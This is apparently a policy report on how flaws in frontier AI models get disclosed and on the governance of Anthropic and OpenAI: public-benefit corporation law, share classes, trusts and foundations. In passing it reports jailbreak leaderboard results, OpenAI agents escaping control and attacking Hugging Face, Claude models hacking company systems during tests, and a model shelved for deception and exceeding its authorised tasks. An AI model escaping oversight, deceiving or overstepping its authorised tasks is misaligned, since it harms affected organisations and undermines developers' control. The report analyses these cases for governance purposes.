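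Telling the developer first gives it a chance to fix the flaw or explain why it is harmless. The Hugging Face attack shows how valuable private notice can be, since OpenAI said it did not know that its agents had escaped. A week's notice might be enough for a jailbreak that nobody has exploited. If attackers are already using the flaw, or the developer refuses to look at it, the reporter should be able to go straight to officials.

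The reporter also has to supply enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Repeating a test is easier with a model such as Qwen, because anyone can download the same version and run Cohere's script. A developer can change a model like Fable 5 on its own servers overnight, so a report about it should include the exact prompts, the full answers and the time of each test. Anthropic could hardly have repeated Amazon's test from the verbal evidence it says the government provided.

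Independent evaluators can have financial interests too. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker of safety risks in December 2026. According to Gray Swan (2026), it pays for the public tests itself, publishes the results and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But it does private work for developers, and it created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The published results matter more than the policy because other researchers can check them for mistakes or bias.

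Officials also need to know how other models perform on the same test. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, combining more than 60 publicly known techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results:

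| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Britain's AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 in June with its own methods, so the zeros don't mean that doing so is impossible. But an official with only Amazon's report would not have known that two competing models had much weaker safeguards. Weak safeguards matter less if a model can't do much harm, so officials have to compare the models' abilities as well. They also shouldn't excuse a dangerous flaw just because it is common. OpenAI is right that other developers have lost control of agents. Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during tests, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*,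 so there is reason to investigate both companies.

### Sharing findings through the Frontier Model Forum

An investor can also warn other developers without going to the government or the press. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

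Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they share with each other only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, safety tests and systems for detecting misuse. Under these rules, Amazon could use a jailbreak that Anthropic shared to protect its own models, but not to win over Anthropic's customers. This makes it safer for developers to be open with competitors.

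When developers share flaws privately, they can protect more people than a report about one model would. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on ChatGPT and Gemini, and if one developer shares it, all three can fix their models before attackers learn of it. An investor can also share a flaw this way without lowering the value of its stake, because the information stays private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models, which helps their business as well as safety.

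But the nine permitted uses don't include telling the authorities about a flaw in another member's model. If Amazon learned of a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model through the Forum and OpenAI did nothing, Amazon might break the agreement by warning officials. The Forum argues that sharing should not automatically trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That concern is reasonable for minor flaws, but when a flaw is serious, officials are left depending on the developer to report it.

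The Forum's independence is also limited because every member except Meta has a reported ownership tie to another member. SpaceX, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither are the Chinese developers. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that companies needed clearer guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law. He also recommended strengthening existing channels between developers and the government instead of creating new ones (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A week later, Amazon's chief executive reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, who had no agreed procedure for judging it.

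In November the Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help in such cases. Like Anthropic's June outline, it has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, but it also specifies how the scores combine. The most important criterion is capability gain, which limits the overall rating, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the flaw would score 0 on that criterion, and the developer would handle it through ordinary security procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

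The Forum could make its private channel more useful to the public by letting members report a serious flaw to government testers if the developer hasn't dealt with it by a fixed deadline. The member would disclose its stake in the developer, and the testers would check the flaw before anyone restricted the model. The Forum says it is exploring how to share information with governments, but it has not announced such a rule.

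## Does being a public-benefit corporation protect safety decisions from investors?

When a developer finds a serious flaw in its model, its board makes the final decision on whether to disclose it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public-benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware, where both are incorporated, created this type of company in 2013. PBC status gives directors who put safety ahead of profit a strong defence if shareholders sue them. But it does little to make reluctant directors prioritise safety, and it doesn't limit the pressure that Amazon or Google can apply as suppliers.

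### What the law asks of directors

A Delaware public-benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Anthropic's is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The wording has changed since 2021, when the charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) noted. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Both purposes are too general to help a board decide whether to disclose a jailbreak this week or next month.

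Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the charter

The law doesn't rank these interests. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares this standard to the business judgment rule, under which courts leave honest, informed business decisions alone.

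Owning stock in a public-benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing stockholders' financial interests against the public's, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. So a director whose Anthropic shares would lose millions of dollars if the company disclosed a flaw can usually still vote on whether to disclose it.

A public-benefit corporation must send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives and standards and assesses how well the company has met them. Delaware does not require an outside audit, and the company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. A flaw discovered just after one statement might not appear until the next, two years later, if the board mentions it at all.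 Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, pointed out that OpenAI's board decides which benefits and harms to report.

OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute. CNA reported that on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. The rule followed long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", according to Delaware News (2025). Anthropic's filing describes the usual balance of three interests, so its directors may weigh a safety measure against its cost to shareholders.

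### Who can sue?

Both companies have a stated purpose of benefiting humanity, but members of the public can't enforce it under PBC law. Under Section 365, directors don't owe a duty to someone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If hackers used Claude to steal a hospital's records, the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight.

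Only shareholders can bring that claim, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares. Two per cent of Anthropic is about 262 million shares, worth around $29 billion at early December's price. Because Anthropic is now listed, a group with about 18,000 shares, worth $2 million, can sue. A charity concerned about AI safety could buy that many, but to sue on the company's behalf it would generally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision.

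OpenAI is still private, so the 2% rule applies. At the price Amazon paid for its stake, a 2% stake would cost about $20 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon all own more than 2%, and Nvidia probably does too. Apart from the foundation, the shareholders best able to enforce OpenAI's public purpose are therefore companies that could lose billions if OpenAI put safety ahead of revenue.

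Amazon and Google can probably sue Anthropic's directors even though their shares carry no votes. To sue, a shareholder must own a minimum percentage of the company's "outstanding shares", with no requirement that those shares carry votes, and both companies own far more than the minimum. Their private agreements with Anthropic might restrict lawsuits, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

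A shareholder could argue that the board neglected the public, or that it neglected profit, since the board must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. An investor that lost billions because Anthropic disclosed a flaw would be more likely to make the second argument. In either case, the shareholder would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision that no sensible person would approve.

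### The first court ruling

According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026), no case law directly addressed PBC directors' duties until July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower needed cash quickly to meet the terms of its debts. Two investment funds that had lent it nearly $109 million, and already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million more if they could turn their loans into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021, and would end up with nearly 85% of the company.

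Shareholders with more than half of MPower's stock asked for a vote on the deal, but a committee of three independent directors approved it instead. Investors who owned nearly 30% of the company sued, saying that the committee should have looked harder for a better offer.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the judge dismissed the investors' suit before trial. The investors had conceded that the committee members were independent and complained only about the price. Because PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests, a complaint about one was not enough. The investors later argued that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, but the judge found that they had raised this too late and without supporting facts. They could have asked to inspect the company's records first, but did not.

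A shareholder who proved that directors had ignored their duty to balance the three interests would still struggle to recover damages from them. Company charters commonly protect directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365, failing to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

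No shareholder is known to have won a suit in Delaware to enforce the balancing requirement. The MPower case is weak evidence about how a court would treat a safety dispute, because nobody in it argued that the company had betrayed its mission. It does show that public-benefit status protects independent directors even when their decision gives control to large investors. If an AI developer short of cash accepted a similar rescue from a cloud provider, its other shareholders might have trouble stopping it.

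### Disclose a flaw now, or wait?

Suppose that Anthropic's board learned in July 2026 of a serious jailbreak that nobody had exploited. The company's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, thezvi noted, or by about $5.2 billion. If disclosing the flaw had eliminated all of that growth, Anthropic would have lost about $570 million in profit at the quarter's adjusted operating margin of 11%.

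Suppose also that keeping quiet carried a 10% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected cost of $200 million. Shareholders would then be about $370 million better off if the board waited. But hospitals, banks and other potential victims would face an expected loss of $1 billion while the flaw remained unfixed. All these figures except the revenue and the margin are invented.

A PBC's board could disclose the flaw immediately. The directors would ask engineers how dangerous it was and the finance team what disclosure would cost, and consider who might get hurt. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each interest. If no director had a conflict, the decision would legally count as satisfying their duties, even though shareholders expected to lose $370 million.

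The same board could instead wait three months. It might conclude that publicity would help attackers before the engineers had a fix, or that the extra revenue would pay for better safeguards. If the directors followed the same process, they would have the same protection. A judge would not ask whether $1 billion of harm to others should have outweighed $370 million of profit.

The safety clause in OpenAI's charter barred directors from using the $370 million as a reason to wait. They could still wait if they believed publicity would put more people at risk.

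An ordinary Delaware corporation would have less freedom, at least formally. As Cook explained, its directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for shareholders, and they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. They could still justify disclosing the flaw by arguing that customers' trust was worth more than the lost profit, and courts would seldom second-guess that prediction. Their position would be weaker if they admitted that disclosure would lose shareholders money overall and that they were doing it anyway to protect the public.

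| Board's decision | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose because customers' trust is worth more than lost sales | Protected | Protected |
| Disclose to protect the public, knowing that shareholders will lose overall | Open to challenge | Protected |
| Wait after considering the risks and the cost | Protected | Protected if the board considered all three interests |
| Wait without looking at the test results | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
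| Miss a legal deadline for reporting an incident | Breaks the law | Breaks the law |

Directors who openly put something else ahead of profit can lose in court, as they did in the earlier case of *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, were the classified-advertising site's controlling shareholders. They were trying to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, which owned 28% of Craigslist and, like Amazon today, was also a competitor, having launched a rival site. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a plan that restricted purchases of large stakes in Craigslist, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy of deliberately not maximising its value for shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster would have had a better argument if Craigslist had been a PBC.

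Public-benefit corporations (PBCs) and ordinary corporations differ most when a company is for sale. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, under a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Cook held that PBC directors don't have this duty, although courts may still examine whether they balanced the interests reasonably. Anthropic's board could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer with a better safety record, even if Amazon used its right to make a counteroffer and offered more.

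Shareholders in either kind of company can also sue if the board fails to monitor its most important risks. Delaware boards must have systems for monitoring "mission-critical" risks, and failing to try is a breach of the duty of loyalty, according to Gadinis's (2026) teaching slides on corporate AI law. After Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream killed three people, the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors for allegedly having no board system to monitor food safety (*Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019).

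For an AI developer, dangerous flaws are a comparable risk. A board that never asked about them could face more legal trouble under this rule than under the PBC law. But the rule mainly ensures that directors hear about a jailbreak. They don't have to tell anyone outside the company unless another law requires it.

### How easily can a company drop the status?

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Nevada required more disclosure than Delaware does. An outsider had to assess the company every year, and the company had to publish a report on its public impact, The Decoder reported. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's public mission. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it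 in 2025, citing state records.

Delaware has also made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter still required a two-thirds vote to do so, among other special voting rules for companies changing their status. Legislators repealed those rules in 2020. The board can now propose the change, and holders of a majority of the votes can normally approve it unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

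Amazon and Google have no vote on whether Anthropic remains a public-benefit corporation. That decision would rest mainly with the board and the founders, who hold voting control. Because they might themselves want to drop the status, it offers weak protection over the long run. However, changing a listed company's charter takes time and attracts publicity, which would still be an obstacle to dropping the status over a single safety decision.

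### What do PBCs publish?

Nearly two dozen Delaware public-benefit corporations are publicly traded or plan to be, according to the law firm Weil, including the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker. Their experience is little evidence of how a company behaves when it finds a dangerous flaw in a powerful technology, but researchers have studied how seriously such companies take their formal duties.

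*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (J. Haskell Murray, 2015) found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had published the reports their states required. Legislators had counted on these reports to keep the companies honest. Many of the companies were small and had few staff, and a listed company with lawyers and analysts watching it would probably do better.

In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most economically significant public-benefit corporations and found most of the stated purposes too vague to have legal force or to act as a reliable check on the company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's purposes have the same weakness. Directors could honestly disagree about whether disclosing a flaw or keeping it secret served the "long term benefit of humanity".

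Investors don't seem to find the PBC form threatening. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that ordinary, profit-seeking venture capital funds were willing to back PBCs. Those investors may have valued the mission or expected it to cost them little. None of the three studies tested whether PBCs disclose defects sooner than other companies.

Anthropic's IPO filing warned investors that the board is protected from liability for informed, disinterested decisions and might not resolve conflicts between the three interests in shareholders' favour, according to CNA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the capitalised term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the 318-page prospectus. Anthropic also warned, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

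These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to complain later that Anthropic hid the possible cost of its mission. They don't specify how large a cost the board would accept. thezvi thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Investors still bought the shares, so they either accepted the risk of expensive safety decisions or didn't expect many.

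OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model on 28 September 2026 amid security concerns, CNA reported. Its charter told directors to disregard shareholders' interests when making such decisions. But ordinary companies also cancel unsafe products, and OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing a faulty model. The clause may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI might have made the same one as an ordinary corporation.

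### Is the form worth having?

Supporters of the form can point out that a PBC's executives can't blame the law for putting profit first, as other executives often do. If an investor tells Anthropic's board that it has to protect the share price, the board's lawyers can answer that the law lets the board protect the public instead. The court dismissed the MPower suit before trial, which matters because even a weak lawsuit can be expensive and distracting. Simmerman and colleagues concluded that informed, disinterested PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility".

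Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had made a similar case for the form in a 2014 article that Cook cited. Strine wrote that a PBC's board can consider which bidder would run the company most responsibly, whereas the *Revlon* rule prevents the board of an ordinary company from doing so when selling it. Writing on AI and corporate governance, Strine (2025) also stressed the "enduring importance" of outside regulation and warned against letting corporations undermine it. These views are compatible because regulation can require good decisions that PBC law only allows.

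Anthropic's directors must weigh the public's interests against other interests, including investors', but the people most at risk from a dangerous model can't enforce that obligation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) claims more than this when it argues that Anthropic's legal structure made safety "an obligation rather than just a marketing narrative".

Critics see this as discretion without accountability. Directors of an ordinary corporation answer to shareholders for the company's value, but directors of a PBC can defend a costly decision as serving the mission and a profitable one as serving shareholders, and a court is unlikely to object to either. Gadinis summed up OpenAI's conversion to a PBC as "Mission authority yields to capital", though the safety clause in OpenAI's charter is a significant exception.

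In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for raising billions from investors who want profit, then letting self-appointed people decide how much of it to give up for humanity. They consider this conflict potentially unmanageable. They named the risk after Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over the company's social mission. According to Fortune (2026), Fried argues that turning OpenAI into a public-benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem.

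The critics have the better argument about enforcement. No shareholder is known to have won a case over how directors balanced profit against public benefit, and the shareholders with the most money at stake have the least reason to sue for more safety. The supporters are right that public-benefit status helps directors who already want to disclose a flaw, although an ordinary corporation's board could usually disclose it too if it had a plausible business reason.

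Amazon or Google could also put more pressure on Anthropic as suppliers than through lawsuits. If Anthropic's directors fear that a public warning will lead to higher chip prices or slower access to new capacity, section 365 does not protect them. They would need to be willing to accept those consequences, so it matters who chooses the directors. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies other than the investors choose most or all of the directors.

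## Who can overrule the investors at Anthropic and OpenAI?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither can vote for its directors. Seven founders and a trust choose the board. At OpenAI, a charity that owns about a quarter of the business appoints the whole board. A large investor in either company therefore can't vote out directors for disclosing a serious flaw or holding back a profitable model. But the people with that power might not use it for safety, and investors can pressure a company in other ways.

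### Anthropic's five classes of shares

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Anthropic has divided these rights among five classes of shares, according to Financial Express's account of the amended prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
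| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In general votes, which include shareholder proposals and elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders could therefore outvote someone who bought every Class A share. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four of the seven can decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through their own Class A shares, according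 to Financial Express.

Delaware law generally lets a class of shareholders vote separately on a charter amendment that would harm the class's rights. Amazon holds about a third of Class N and Google nearly as much, so together they could probably block such an amendment. This power protects the terms of their own shares but does not let them decide whether Anthropic reports a jailbreak.

Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, the blog of AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. An employee who gives stock away can therefore keep some influence over the limited matters that Class E shareholders vote on.

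### Who chooses Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees own no Anthropic stock, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and arranged for the number of directors it elects to grow in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

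NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The prospectus also gives them no direct power to withdraw a model. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the board or replace their directors with people who would vote against it. That might work for a release planned months ahead, but it would be too slow for a jailbreak that needs a decision the same day.

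The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, worked out that this left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. The seat was still vacant in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the prospectus named only six directors.

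Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. So when the government demanded in June that Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, the trust's three directors could not have outvoted Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. There is no evidence that the board split this way, but for at least five months the trust did not have the working majority that Anthropic had announced in April.

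Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees, but Kingston counted only three before the listing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Fontaine has long run CNAS, the think tank that proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks after the Fable 5 shutdown. Kingston thought the trust might cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. thezvi likewise saw it as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

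Trustees without technical expertise must rely on others to tell them how dangerous a flaw is. They can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai). Such a review could help them check what executives tell them, but it would not give them a veto.

The ban on owning stock covers the trustees but not the directors they appoint. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, holds 176,050 Anthropic shares, worth about $14.6 million at the IPO price. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists him and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the IPO, and a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the third director appointed by the trust, expressed interest in up to $300 million. Narasimhan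 would lose about $660,000 if the shares fell by 4.5%, which is unlikely to sway someone as wealthy as he is. Still, the people who would vote on a disclosure are not as financially independent as the trustees.

### Could the founders and employees get rid of the trust?

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus lets the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, similarly told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to delay a model for more testing, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

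They would do this by dissolving the trust, which according to NPR requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the Class F share counted in that vote, the founders would have their majority without the employees. The shareholder condition therefore makes sense only if the vote excludes Class F and counts Class A, perhaps with Class E.

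The founders own about 22% of Anthropic's Class A shares, or roughly 1.67 billion of about 7.5 billion, and would need about 2.1 billion more for a majority. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about 2.4 billion shares at the first day's closing price of around $97. If none of that belongs to the founders and all of it can vote, the founders and employees would have about 54% of Class A. If the $232 billion includes the founders' stakes, the two groups together would have about 32%. Unexercised employee options carry no votes and would lower both figures, while Class E votes would raise them.

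Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible, but employees may not have enough votes to help the founders remove the trust. If united, the founders would need the votes of about 36% of the Class A shares they don't own, and could seek those that employees can't supply from venture capital funds and public investors. Investors can't remove the trust alone. Amazon and Google apparently couldn't help the founders do it, because their Class N shares have no vote.

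The founders couldn't use this route to reverse a decision quickly or quietly, because every founder has a veto over dissolving the trust and a listed company needs weeks to call a shareholder vote. The threat of dissolution might still make trustees cautious about a long dispute. When Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. Israel said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Tallarita's scenario suggests that staff and founders could at least threaten something similar.

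The trust agreement is not public. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. loops found no such override in the charter that applied shortly before the listing, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Until Anthropic publishes the agreement, outsiders can't be sure that NPR's two conditions are the only way to weaken the trust.

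### When does founder control end?

The founders lose their special vote if Founder LLC has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They keep the vote even if they give away the 80% of their stock that they have pledged to charity. The trust's power has no end date, though Lichtenberg noted that shareholders and founders can amend it.

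After the founders' control ends, holders of Class A stock will decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Standard reported that the board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought a large block of voting stock would need at least two elections to replace most of the directors shareholders elect, and the trust would still control a majority of the board. The trust will therefore matter more in the long run, because it would be the only body left that could outvote shareholders in choosing the board.

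### What did the attorneys general require of OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that runs OpenAI's business. It can also remove them, no matter how much new investors dilute its stake.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, and they could have challenged the October 2025 restructuring in court. Delaware's Kathy Jennings chose not to object, on conditions that included these:

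- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
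- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, along with a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

The most unusual of these conditions is that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, but somebody has to decide which questions those are. Suppose a model sometimes goes beyond the task a user has given it. If OpenAI's executives present this to the board as a safety problem, the directors must ignore lost revenue, but if they present it as a problem of product quality, the directors may treat it like any other business decision. Directors could also take revenue into account on safety questions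 by arguing that OpenAI needs it to build safe AI before a less careful competitor builds a dangerous one.

### How independent is the foundation?

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, which is a stronger power than any Anthropic's trust has, because the committee can act on one model without replacing any directors. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how to break and protect AI systems, so the committee has technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees seem to lack.

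The foundation, however, is less separate from the business. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a risky release, the foundation's board could replace them, but most of its members would be judging their own decision. The requirement for a second foundation director who is not on the company's board improved this only slightly.

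The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. At the price Amazon paid, a 23% stake would be worth about $230 billion, so a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation $23 billion. The charity would then have less to give away, though its directors would not lose that money personally. Anthropic's trust has no endowment tied to Anthropic's share price.

The attorneys general can enforce the commitments if the foundation does not, which gives OpenAI an outside check that Anthropic lacks. Bonta's lawsuit over the agent attacks, filed in November 2026, names the foundation as well as the business. He could not have used the restructuring agreement to prevent those attacks, though, and the safety committee could not have acted either, because OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped.

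Microsoft cannot appoint OpenAI's directors, but its licence might let it offer a model that OpenAI's safety committee has blocked. The committee can halt releases by OpenAI and the companies it controls, which do not include Microsoft. The licence lets Microsoft offer OpenAI's models until 2032, subject to safety guardrails. The public terms don't make clear whether Microsoft would have to withhold a model it had already received if the committee stopped OpenAI from releasing it. This matters because Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without a joint board's approval.

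| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Executives or the board; the trust only through its directors | Executives, the board or the foundation's safety committee |
| Who can order a disclosure? | Executives or the board | Executives or the board; the committee perhaps, as a safety measure |
| What may directors weigh on safety? | Shareholders' returns, people affected and the public purpose | The mission only |
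| Who can remove the directors? | The trust removes its own; founders control the vote on the rest | The foundation |
| Who can remove those people? | Trustees elect their successors; all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust | The foundation's board chooses its own members; attorneys general can go to court |
| What can investors do without votes? | Withhold new capital, charge more for new computing capacity, go to the government | The same; Microsoft can also deploy models under its licence |

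### Pressure that doesn't need a vote

Investors would hurt Anthropic less by withholding capital than they once would have, because its listing raised so much cash. Suppliers still set the price of computing capacity it has not yet booked, and neither its founders nor its trustees can overrule Amazon on the price of Amazon's chips. Nothing in either company's structure prevents an investor from reporting a flaw to officials, as Amazon did in June. This helps safety, because founders who wanted to hide a problem could not use their votes to silence an investor who knew about it.

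Investors can also influence decisions through the stock price. Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to press the company. A fall in the price would also directly affect the people who control Anthropic. If the shares fell by $5 after a disclosure, each founder would lose about $1.2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so each would bear about $240 million of that loss and their charities would bear the rest. A founder who believed the donations would save lives might mind the charities' loss just as much.

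Many Anthropic employees joined because they care about safety, and they could warn the board about a flaw or resign in protest. But their savings now depend on the company's share price, and non-founders could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first trading day. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expected the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

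### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

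This is good evidence that a frontier developer with impatient investors can stop a model and admit why. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's legal structure was responsible, because Jain pointed to company standards, not to an order from the foundation's committee. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready in November, so the delay set OpenAI back only weeks.

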